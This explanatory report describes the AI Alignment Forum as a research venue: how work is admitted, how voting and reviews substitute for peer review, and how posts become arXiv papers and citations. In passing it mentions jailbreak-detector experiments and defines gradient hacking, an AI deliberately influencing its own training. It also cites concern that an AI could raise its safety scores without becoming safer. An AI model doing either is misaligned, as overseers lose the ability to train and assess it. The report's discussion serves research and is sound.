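# The AI Alignment Forum as a Research Publication Venue

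## What the Alignment Forum is, how work is admitted and who publishes there

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. It opened in 2018. Anyone can read it, but only a small group of vetted members can post there directly. The team behind LessWrong, a larger open forum about rationality and AI, runs both sites from one codebase and one database. Many alignment researchers announce results on the forum and answer each other's arguments there, much as other scientists do in journals and at conferences.

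This report uses some terms from academic publishing. In peer review, an editor or conference organiser sends a manuscript to experts, who assess it and recommend accepting or rejecting it before publication. A preprint is a paper made public by its authors before peer review or without it. Most machine-learning preprints go to arXiv, a free server whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. Machine learning's main outlets are conferences, large annual meetings that choose papers by peer review and usually publish them as proceedings. A workshop is a smaller meeting alongside a conference, with lighter review and usually no formal proceedings, where people often present unfinished work.

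### Why a forum and not a journal

The forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015 according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* topic page. The older site served one school of thought, agent foundations, which studies mathematically what an idealised reasoning agent is and how it would behave. The LessWrong team opened a test version of the new site in July 2018. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold (2018) explained that the old site was hard to maintain and that researchers with different approaches needed to be in contact. The full launch followed on 29 October, when LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), presented the site as a new hub for technical research in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*.

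The founders wrote at the time that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that with the internet they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. (Plans for a journal came later, and the one described in *An Alignment Journal* would have paid reviewers.) They estimated that the field had only 50 to 100 people, who were publishing on company blogs, personal sites and LessWrong.

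The team asked the people it had invited to the test version how often they would like to see various kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). The 34 who answered wanted informal discussion of methods and background assumptions, which a journal would not have printed, almost as often as new research. They gave it 4.1, compared with 4.4 for new theoretical research and 4.2 for new machine-learning research. Together they expected to write about one post a day. By August 2021 the site held roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred researchers. That is about two posts a day, although the team had copied some of the early posts from LessWrong.

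### How work gets onto the forum

Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so the forum is effectively a filtered view of the larger site. A member's post appears on both sites at once, without prior approval.

Everyone else can get work onto the forum in two ways. The older way is to publish on LessWrong and wait for a member or administrator to promote the post or comment, which makes it appear on the forum as well. Any member can promote a comment. The practice for posts has varied. At one stage, eight named people could promote posts, and other members could only suggest them. After promotion, the author can answer members' comments under the piece and, under the original rules, could also vote on other forum content.

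Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work on the forum itself. In a notice titled *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, the forum promises them a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the answer is no. Meanwhile, the piece goes up on LessWrong whatever the outcome, where people can read and discuss it. Rejection therefore matters much less than at a journal. The author loses the forum's approval and some of its readers, but the work is already public.

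Membership is much harder to get. In 2021 the administrators said the forum had 50 to 100 members and that working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify, even for people doing very good work. An offer would probably come only after several existing members were excited about someone's research. The administrators had given the same range in 2018, so it may never have been a careful count, and it is not a reliable figure for the forum's size in 2026.

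The bar for membership is high because members can also promote non-members' posts to the forum. In 2021 Habryka compared members to curators, or to the editors of a journal and the programme committee of a conference. He said that most people with posts on the forum were not members, and that a few members did almost all of the promoting. The group that selects non-members' work is therefore much smaller than the membership, and the only published criteria for its choices have been relevance and quality.

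In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), an academic who was not a member described trying to publish a co-written review of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The academic had applied for membership three times and heard nothing, except through a personal contact who asked on their behalf. The moderators advised posting on LessWrong and hoping for promotion. The academic did not want the review to appear only there, because colleagues would see LessWrong as a site about rationality. The review reached the forum through a member's account, but the software let the main author of a post reply to comments while blocking a co-author who was not a member.

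In the discussion under that post, Habryka apologised, called the reply problem a bug and promised to fix it that night. He explained that the team never answered membership applications individually and used them as information for its next round of invitations. He recommended posting on LessWrong, where readers can respond immediately. If nobody has promoted the piece after a day, the author can message the team through the site's chat button and get a yes or no within 24 hours. The academic had never realised that the button was for chat. Habryka was handling one or two such requests a month.

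They also disagreed about how open the forum was. The academic had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get the review onto the forum. Habryka thought the forum's bar was well below a journal's, since anyone could post on LessWrong and most useful comments by academics would quickly reach the forum. Both can be right, since the forum's standard was probably lower but the conference had a procedure that a stranger could follow. Habryka defended the closed design by saying that researchers had told the team, almost unanimously, that they would not take part in an open online forum. He was also wary of a formal submission queue, because authors who have spent dozens of hours on a piece resent being rejected without explanation. But by the end of the exchange he was sketching one, and the three-day queue closely follows that sketch.

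The team's ambitions for the site have shrunk since 2021, when the administrators hoped it would become "the archive and library of the field". A team member later wrote that it was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and considered renaming it or shutting it down. New research was still appearing there in June 2026.

### Rules on AI-written posts

The biggest recent change to admission comes from LessWrong's rules on text written by large language models (LLMs). These rules should also apply to forum authors, since every forum post is also a LessWrong post.

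The first version, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, appeared in March 2025. It let established users write with AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers may not use AI text. An autonomous AI agent may contribute only with a human who puts in real effort and vouches for the result, and the main author must be an existing human account. The one exception is for an agent with little-known information that it believes would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

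In early 2026 the administrators conceded that the clause on style had worked as a ban on AI writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else. Their replacement policy, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put AI output in a visibly labelled block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing, code, and facts that an author found with a model's help are exempt. The administrators reason that a post is a kind of testimony, so a reader who asks why the author is confident of a claim should not learn that the author never really held it.

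Software now scores posts by both new and established users for signs of AI writing. It automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, which the administrators said they would lower. This is a new hurdle for forum members, who otherwise publish without approval, but it does not assess the research itself.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments because he feared having to label several of his widely read posts as AI-written. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had given each a score of zero. They were less willing to let authors decide for themselves, because even users with high karma (a score based on readers' votes) had misjudged whether they stood behind AI-edited text.

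### What went to the forum and what went to arXiv

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the two outlets in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), for which they collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. In March 2022, they took every forum post except meetup announcements. For arXiv, they started from a bibliography that others had compiled in 2020 and added papers from two more bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading.

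To sort this material by subject, the researchers ran the title and abstract of each item through SPECTER, a language model that turns a scientific text into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so they used the first few paragraphs instead. They then divided the items into five groups with a standard clustering method. They chose the groups' names by looking at who wrote the most in each, and checked the names against the most common words.

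Three groups leaned towards the forum: the conceptual foundations of alignment, the study of human values, and AI governance. The two applied groups leaned towards arXiv. One dealt with AI systems that act in an environment, the other with systems such as language models that turn an input into an output. This split is not surprising, given that the forum grew out of a site for mathematical theory. Forum posts usually had one author or a few, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that the number of groups was partly a matter of judgement, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact boundaries between groups.

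Alignment papers on arXiv grew as fast as forum posts once the team expanded its collection. In the original counts, arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept climbing. The team suspected that recent papers were missing, since the bibliography behind the collection dated from 2020. To test this, they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they already had from other papers that those cited. Given one of each, it would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four. They ran it on everything in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept the papers that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 to the collection.

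A classifier of that quality will have included a fair number of papers that are not about alignment, so the new total is rough. It is still enough to show that comparing 2,138 with 707 does not give the forum's share of the field. Posts and papers are also different units, since a post can be written in an afternoon.

Members of the same group also surveyed alignment researchers in 2022. About half of the 22 respondents seemed to communicate their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. The sample was small, and the survey went out with a blog post, which probably favoured people who read such posts.

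Both findings are now out of date. The closest thing to a current count is a database that a newcomer to the field built in 2026, using Claude to read and sort papers. It covers only papers and lists close to 4,000 on AI safety since 2020. Its compiler found them by following citations and warned that blog posts were underrepresented, so the database cannot be used to update the comparison with the forum.

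### Researchers at AI companies

Company researchers' current posts do not fit the old division between theory and applied work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, has used the forum for years to post experimental work. In April 2024 it posted its first "progress update", a collection of early results, replications and negative results that did not yet meet its bar for a paper. The team credited the idea to similar updates from Anthropic.

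The second update, in March 2025, reported a setback in the team's work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had been testing sparse autoencoders, a tool that they and much of the field had put a lot of work into. A sparse autoencoder converts the numbers a language model computes as it processes text into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept the model uses. If so, a detector that relies on a few of these features should pick out what matters and work well on unfamiliar inputs.

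The team tried this on spotting harmful requests. It trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request). A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its own dataset.

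The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It had not thought the material suited a paper. A conference might have accepted the experiment, but the team also used the post to tell other researchers what it was giving up and which projects it still thought worthwhile, and such advice is hard to fit into a conventional paper.

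Nanda used posts in the same way when the team's whole approach changed. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), dated 1 December 2025, was about two blog posts he had published the day before. In them he argued for work that researchers can test on today's models, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. The team's running list, Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, includes five more posts from about a week in June 2026 and a job advertisement. One of the five, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, is a short note on a surprising result. Most of the safety-relevant behaviour of Gemini, the company's main model, seemed to come from its initial training and from supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warned against assuming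 the same of other companies' models. Some of the team's other posts are little more than a paper's abstract with a link to arXiv.

Anthropic publishes similar material on its own sites. Its interpretability team still issues informal notes, and in *Circuits Updates* (2026) it asks readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Other safety work goes on the company's Alignment Science Blog. Researchers elsewhere cite these pages as they would papers. For example, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the Alignment Science Blog, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong alongside arXiv preprints.

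A company with its own site does not need the forum to publish, but posting there reaches readers from many organisations in one place. Already in 2022, Kirchner and colleagues noted that authors cross-posted or announced a substantial fraction of the field's blog posts and reports on the forum. The company also gets a comment thread on a site it does not run. Under the sparse autoencoder post, one researcher copied over an exchange from X and listed three other results in which simple methods had done well on tasks used to showcase autoencoders. In one of them, linear probes could also find misleading patterns in a dataset, the task for which the DeepMind team had found its autoencoders useful.

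## What takes the place of peer review

The Alignment Forum has no referees. In its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the administrators list "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')" among their reasons for preferring a forum to a journal. They meant that many readers vote on a post after it appears, whereas a journal would ask two or three experts to report on it beforehand.

Referees look for errors, suggest improvements and help an editor select what to publish. Their approval also leaves a record that someone qualified has checked the work. On the forum, votes do much of the selecting, while comments and private feedback on drafts do most of the checking and improving. The forum mostly lacks a record of this checking, so a reader can rarely tell whether an expert has gone through a post in detail.

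### Votes, comments and private feedback

Users can vote for or against a post or comment, or cast a strong vote, which counts for more, especially if they have a lot of karma. The forum keeps its own karma, separate from LessWrong's, so a post's score there reflects the votes of forum members. Because the administrators vet members closely, this score is closer to expert opinion than the post's LessWrong score.

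Voters do not have to check a post or give a reason for their vote, and they may vote for it because it is important, well written or on their side of an argument, so a post with high karma can still be wrong. In 2021, one forum user suggested that anyone reviewing posts in depth should start with those with the most karma, because it was especially important to find flaws in posts that so many people liked.

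Comments are more useful for finding errors, since a commenter can point to a specific mistake for the author to correct. But no editor makes sure that a qualified person comments. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a proposal posted on the forum in 2021, argued that posts there rarely got feedback as deep as a referee's report. One researcher replied that they avoided the forum for months at a time while working, and then had little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post. The founders of the new Alignment Journal made a similar complaint in *An Alignment Journal*, writing that only the most popular informal work reliably gets deep expert review. The founders were promoting an alternative, but plenty of forum users agreed with them.

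Researchers get much of their best feedback before they post, by sharing drafts with colleagues in private Google Docs. This catches errors while they are still easy to fix. But this feedback depends on whom the author knows, and other readers never see it. They can only look at who is thanked at the end of a post and guess how closely those people read the draft.

Academic referees do not always do better. A physicist who commented on the journal proposal said that the only useful thing a referee had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo. Another commenter saw academic review mainly as quality control. They thought that the most valuable feedback suggests combining two ideas into something new, and that such suggestions are more likely to come up in a comment thread or a shared draft. So the forum may be as good as a journal at improving work that interests people, but it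 is worse at making sure that every piece gets some attention.

### The yearly LessWrong Review

Forum posts also go through the LessWrong Review, a yearly look back that LessWrong describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It runs over the winter, and posts are one to two years old when people review them. In announcing the round that began in December 2025, the team argued under the heading *Are we full of bullshit?* that most questions on the site have no easy experiment to settle them, so people need to go back to the posts that once excited them and check whether they still make sense.

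The review has three phases. For about two weeks, users cast preliminary votes, and posts with at least two positive votes go forward. During the next month, users write reviews, special comments that assess a post. Posts with at least one review then go to a final vote, and the voting page makes voters at least skim the reviews first.

In the final vote, each person has 500 points. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a vote of 1 uses one point, a 4 uses ten and a 9 uses 45. Eleven votes of 9 would use nearly all the points, which encourages people to save their strongest votes for a few posts. The team also gives more weight to users whose strong votes count for more, so established users have more influence. In the first review, the team hid authors' names from voters, much as many conferences hide them from referees. Raemon (2024) wrote in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*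 that the team had since mostly moved away from this.

The review is selective. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026), LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts on all subjects in 2024. Voters nominated 671 of them, and 196, or 4% of all the posts, received at least one review and a positive vote total. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

The review is less good at finding errors, because a post gets in only if people vote for it. One commenter on the December 2025 announcement objected that the process includes no attempt to prove anything false, and proposed an "anti-review" of posts that were popular at the time but turned out to be wrong. Another replied that anyone who wants such a list can compare the most upvoted posts with the review's results. But that comparison would not show what was wrong with the posts.

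Another commenter noticed that critics have a reason not to write reviews. A post with no reviews cannot reach the final vote, so the first person to write a critical review helps the post advance. But if a critical review earns at least 10 karma, the site displays it whenever it features the post, which gives critics some reason to write one. Even so, the team member who reported that round's results said that few of the reviews had influenced their own votes.

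The review has sometimes worked much like a good referee's report. Alex Turner posted a mathematical argument that AI systems with a wide range of goals would tend to seek power. In the review of 2019's posts, John Wentworth accepted Turner's definition of power and praised the proof, but spent most of his review on what the post did wrong and how to fix it. Turner published a rewritten version for the same round. The person who proposed the alignment journal considered Wentworth's review the most useful feedback they had recently seen on the forum.

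The delay is a bigger problem in alignment than in most fields. Bowkis and colleagues point out that later research or real-world failures usually reveal overlooked errors. In alignment, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

### An experiment with in-depth reviews

In 2021, alignment researchers Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to find out what proper peer review of forum posts would involve. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they set out to review posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. The LessWrong team supported the project but did not run it.

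The three organisers asked forum users to suggest posts because their own choices would have leaned towards subjects they knew well. They would consider any research, but not podcast transcripts or links to surveys. Several people suggested their own work. One regular contributor wanted authors to be able to invite attacks on ideas they felt sure of, so that readers would have more confidence in a post that survived. The organisers had a similar idea, in which an author could request a review of a polished piece and the piece would then be tagged as peer-reviewed, which would have given the forum a record of review that it lacks.

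One user worried that public criticism would make some authors uncomfortable enough to stop writing. Academic review is usually private, and this user thought reviewers should ask authors' permission and give them an easy way to decline. The organisers replied that anyone who publishes on an open forum for researchers should value a thoughtful review. But they agreed to make a habit of telling authors in advance, and for the first two reviews they had already asked people what they wanted reviewed. Neither side had evidence about how many authors public reviews would deter.

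Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, on Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*. Demski proposed that an AI should learn norms of correct behaviour from human feedback without treating any of that feedback as fully reliable. The main example was language, since people learn to speak English well although nobody can state all its rules.

Perret thought language was a poor example because it has no single standard of correct use. Newspapers and novels, for instance, follow different norms. An AI that used language better than any person would therefore be better at many separate tasks rather than closer to one ideal. Perret also objected that the post left key terms such as "feedback" and "process" undefined, and that a technical section at the end belonged in a separate post. Demski had also not argued in the post that solving these problems was necessary for safety, though a later post did.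 Despite these objections, Perret's overall verdict was favourable.

Forum posts seldom get such a detailed reading in public, and most of it would have been more useful to Demski before publication. It dealt mainly with Demski's argument and presentation, and much less with whether the technical section was correct. The project did not lead to an official process, and the forum still had none nearly two years later.

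### The argument over an official review

The administrators returned to the question in January 2023. In *Review AI Alignment posts...*, they wrote that many people had told them they wanted more review. The administrators had held back because the field did not yet have shared standards of quality and nobody had the time to run a review process well. For the time being, they suggested using the LessWrong Review as a trial and asked for reviews of the alignment posts in it.

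Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, was not optimistic about peer review. He had often complained that alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them, but he thought reviewers could fix this only if they had better judgement than the authors, which he did not expect. He also thought they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing. He wanted reviews to be detailed, because he could judge evidence more easily once someone had shown where it was stronger or weaker than it looked. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, felt the same way about a forum review.

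One commenter replied that reviewers do not need better judgement than authors, and only need to make different mistakes. This is right in principle, and it is why people ask a colleague to check their work even when the colleague is no better at it. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still did not expect the forum's likely reviewers to catch problems. He thought that forum commenters rarely engaged with the details of a post, and that most did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

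A member of the LessWrong team thought the sceptics' position was self-defeating, because Shah and Shlegeris presumably trusted their own judgement over that of the authors who frustrated them, and so could write good reviews themselves. Shah answered that he already did, mostly on papers and in private. He said that making this feedback public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. The team member also thought the field would find it useful to know whether a review's top-ranked work was controversial. Shah replied that people in the field already knew this, since almost any work was controversial outside its own school of thought.

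Shah had raised a different objection in the forum's early years, when some people wanted the forum to rank alignment research. He estimated that only one person from OpenAI's safety team and one from DeepMind's really took part in it. In his view, forum users would therefore be rating work by people whose ideas of good research were very different from their own, and outsiders would take the ranking as the whole field's verdict. Another researcher objected that anything published can mislead a non-expert, but Shah thought a formal review was worse because it looks more authoritative than one person's comment.

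Another commenter in the 2023 discussion thought the solution was to pay for expert reviews. Criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable for authors and hard work for reviewers, so researchers will produce too little of it on their own. Existing journals and conferences do not provide enough either, since they have few reviewers who know alignment and even a good venue takes about four months. The commenter proposed a journal with its own pool of paid experts, which would reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. This would at least address Shah's doubts about who the reviewers would be. Someone else preferred to spend the money on reviews of forum posts, so that researchers would not have to follow another outlet. The founders of the Alignment Journal later adopted paid review, as they explain in *An Alignment Journal*.

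### Two influential posts

Two posts from 2022 show what the existing system can do and how slowly it can work. In one, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly specify what people care about. People form concepts through learning, so the genome cannot encode where in the brain those concepts will end up. Alignment researchers were interested because the designers of an AI that learns its own concepts face a similar difficulty.

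In the yearly review, a critic identified a gap in this argument. Evolution had built circuits for controlling behaviour long before the cortex, the part of the brain that does much of the learning. It then connected the cortex to those circuits through signals about the state of the body. The cortex learns partly by predicting these signals, which gives the genome a way to access many of the beliefs that mattered in evolution. A good referee might make this kind of substantive criticism, but the critic thought the post had already confused many people by the time of the review.

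The other post, *Simulators*, argued that people should think of a language model as something that can simulate many characters rather than as an agent with its own goals. It ranked third among 339 nominated posts in the preliminary votes, according to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. But a review collected on the forum under *Reviews (All Years)* called the post's central thesis wrong and said that many people had confidently drawn false conclusions from it. The reviewer thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had already explained the problem in another post. A language model learns to predict text, and predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.

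The post's author responded that it mostly said obvious things, and that people who found it controversial had usually misread it. Another reviewer also found it obvious at first, but came to value having a name for the idea. These people could not agree on what the post claimed or whether it was true. Before publication, a referee could have asked the author to say exactly which claims were new.

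Authors also use the review to correct themselves. One had found that computing hardware was improving more slowly than Moore's law predicts, and had taken this as a reason to expect slower progress in AI. The author withdrew that conclusion because the analysis had counted only calculations with 32-bit numbers. AI systems now mostly use less precise numbers, and hardware has improved faster than Moore's law at calculations with them.

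None of this is evidence about typical posts, because reviewers tend to choose work that people already talk about. Careful reviewing also takes a long time. One reviewer spent about eight hours on one post and the paper behind it, half of that rereading and catching up with earlier work, and still warned that the subject was outside their expertise. At that rate, reviewing all 671 posts nominated by voters from 2024 would take one person about three years of full-time work. Most posts never get this kind of reading, so a lack of public criticism is weak evidence that a post is right. To find out how often forum posts contain serious errors, someone would have to review a random sample of them.

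## How forum posts become arXiv papers and citations

Posts on the Alignment Forum are public, but researchers elsewhere may never come across them. Academics mostly find earlier work by searching Google Scholar and following references in papers. In January 2023, a user complained in *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* that neither site had an easy way to cite a post, unlike the mathematics site MathOverflow. One commenter thought a citation tool would be simple to add but not very useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. The essayist Gwern replied that adding a few hidden tags to each page's code had been enough to get gwern.net indexed.

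Another user, Yalvacer, also asked for a citation tool in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, and guessed that the lack of one helped explain why reports written for policymakers largely ignore research on the two sites. The lack of a tool is probably a small part of the explanation, since anyone can type out a reference by hand. The lack of formal review gives policy analysts a stronger reason to be wary of the research.

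### The case for arXiv

Authors who want academic readers can put a version of their post on arXiv. In August 2022, one researcher urged forum authors to do this much more often. An arXiv paper appears in Google Scholar and in the newsletters that list new papers. It also collects citations, and Google Scholar shows the total in search results. People are more likely to read a paper that others have cited, and some of them will cite it too. The researcher added that an arXiv version establishes who had an idea first, and that machine-learning authors look more credible citing arXiv than citing a forum.

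The researcher wanted only the minority of LessWrong posts that would fit in on arXiv to go there, especially those meant for readers outside the forum. One commenter doubted that even this was worth doing except for status, since a web search on an AI safety topic already brought up the forum first and a web page is easier to read than a PDF. But many professional readers do not search that way. Another commenter, who had worked as a consultant summarising research for government and industry, said that this work almost always excluded anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication databases.

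### What it costs to convert a post

The researcher estimated that submitting to arXiv takes less than an hour if everything goes well. A commenter with 28 papers there said it usually took under 15 minutes. These figures are for uploading something that already looks like a paper, and getting a post to that stage can take weeks.

One author logged the time spent turning a conceptual post about why people work on agent foundations into a paper. Writing the post had taken perhaps 20 hours, and converting it took 89. David Manheim, who had pushed for the paper, spent another 20 to 60 hours and was surprised that the total was probably closer to 150. Manheim thought much of this time was well spent because it went into new text, figures and citations, but saw no real value in the hours they spent adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting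 system most machine-learning researchers use.

Authors can pay for some of this work. Manheim's team spent a couple of thousand dollars on editing a series of posts into a single report. A member of the LessWrong team nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs but shelved it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted the best forum work on arXiv but warned against making it too easy to submit posts there. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours should probably stay off arXiv. He worried about annoying the moderators, who had told some professors that they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. But hours are a crude measure of quality. The agent foundations paper took well under 300 hours by its authors' estimates, and arXiv accepted it.

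### Three attempts

The most successful conversion of a post into a paper began before the forum existed. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a post classifying the forms of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. Manheim pushed to turn the post into a paper, which was on arXiv by March 2018, four months before the test version of the forum opened.

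Converting the post into a paper took Manheim, Garrabrant and their helpers about a hundred hours, partly because Manheim disagreed with some of the post and extended it. The paper received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues cited it when discussing the danger that an AI system could improve its safety scores without becoming safer. Großmann cited it the same year in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* to argue that training can optimise a poor substitute for what people want.

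Neel Nanda had a much harder time with a post on grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) worked out how a small network learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from zero at 113, as hours do at 12. The network represented each number *x* by sin(*wx*) and cos(*wx*) for a few frequencies *w*. It then used trigonometric identities to combine *x* and *y*, and scored each possible answer *z* using cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *z*)), which is highest when *z* is the correct sum. This method developed gradually, well before the network's performance on new examples suddenly improved.

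Nanda saved the post as a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content arXiv does not accept. Hendrycks had heard that one moderator liked the research, and he and others blamed the formatting. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason.

A substantially revised version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), appeared on arXiv in January 2023. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, selected it for an oral presentation and listed it as a "top 25% paper". Nanda later reported that it had received more than 100 citations in less than a year. He called a decent share of them "semi-fake" because people were citing the paper only to show that the field existed. He cared more about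 how many papers would not exist without his team's paper.

Nanda thought that revising the work for the conference had made the writing and experiments much better, although some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He also thought that a widely shared Twitter thread had done more than the conference to make people aware of it. The paper had new co-authors, a major revision and a lot of publicity, so its citations are not a good guide to what a forum author would gain simply by uploading a post to arXiv.

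In the third case, Steven Byrnes hired someone to turn *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a long series of posts, into a PDF. arXiv rejected it without saying why. Byrnes could think of several possible reasons, including the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, and an unusual mix of disciplines with little mathematics. He put it on OSF, another open repository, and was satisfied with that. OSF gives readers a stable copy to cite, but it probably reaches fewer machine-learning researchers, who follow arXiv more closely.

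Formatting does not fully explain which papers arXiv accepts. It accepted a report from Manheim's team that was not written in LaTeX and used screenshots for diagrams, but did not accept Nanda's LaTeX version. Another commenter believed that the moderators were hostile to AI safety and to independent researchers without a PhD. Manheim had never had this problem, even when he posted without an affiliation or submitted a paper that he later considered too poorly researched for arXiv. Because the moderators explain so little, an author cannot be sure before converting a post that arXiv will accept it.

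### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

arXiv's moderators are mostly unpaid volunteers. They decide whether a submission is a suitable type of work for the site and meets a basic standard. First-time authors may also need an endorsement from someone who already publishes there. In 2022, an academic email address was often enough to avoid this, which was no help to people working outside universities.

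Since October 2025, arXiv has considered computer science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Moderators could previously accept such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. The same page quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new results. arXiv complained that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reported. It may extend the rule to other subjects if they receive similar waves of AI-generated papers, according to The Decoder.

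The rule should have little effect on experimental posts such as Nanda's, which report new results. It matters much more for the conceptual work that Kirchner and colleagues found concentrated on the forum. Several of the posts the researcher recommended for arXiv in 2022 were long arguments about the risks of advanced AI or when it will arrive, which a moderator could easily classify as position papers. Hendrycks had advised authors to put philosophical pieces in arXiv's section on computers and society, but that section is part of computer science, so the new rule covers it. A survey of interpretability research, like the one an academic struggled to get onto the forum in 2021, would also need prior acceptance.

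The boundary is not always clear. The Goodhart paper is conceptual, but it offers a new classification and might count as research. Papers that do fall under the rule must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before they can go on arXiv, and promotion on the forum does not count.

They can still use another repository, as Byrnes did. Stanford Libraries, for example, responded to the rule by reminding Stanford authors that the university's repository gives preprints a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to cite. Forum authors without a university affiliation would need an open service such as OSF.

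### How papers cite forum posts

Many authors don't turn their posts into arXiv papers, and other researchers cite the posts directly. No large study seems to have counted how often this happens. The reference lists of three recent alignment papers illustrate the range but may not be representative.

Bowkis and colleagues cite five forum items among 35 references, three from the Alignment Forum and two from LessWrong, none of them for an experimental result. They cite one post for the concept of gradient hacking, in which an AI system deliberately influences its own training, and another for a plan to hand safety research over to AI. They cite the other three for their arguments. Two discuss how to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same mistakes, and the third, a brief note in the forum's "shortform" format, supports their point that errors in alignment research may be discovered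 too late.

Four of the five cited items have an author who co-wrote the paper or is thanked in it for contributions or comments. These citations are good evidence that alignment researchers treat posts as part of their literature, but weak evidence that posts reach anyone else.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) has one forum post among its 58 references, cited for the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether developers train a system towards the right goal, and inner alignment concerns whether the system adopts that goal. The reference lists "Alignment Forum" as the author instead of the person who wrote the post, so that person gets no credit, and anyone searching for citations of their work would miss this one.

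Großmann's list of about 94 references includes several unreviewed web pages from Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, but no forum posts. Großmann does cite the Goodhart paper, as do Bowkis and colleagues. A count of links to the forum and LessWrong would miss both citations, so it would underestimate how much research that began as posts has influenced later papers.

Researchers also sometimes cite a post for a method. The best-known example is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced on LessWrong in 2020. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that final prediction step to earlier layers to show what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research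 on language models, cites the post directly and describes the method as widely used. It also cites critics who think the method gives a very incomplete account of what causes a model's output.

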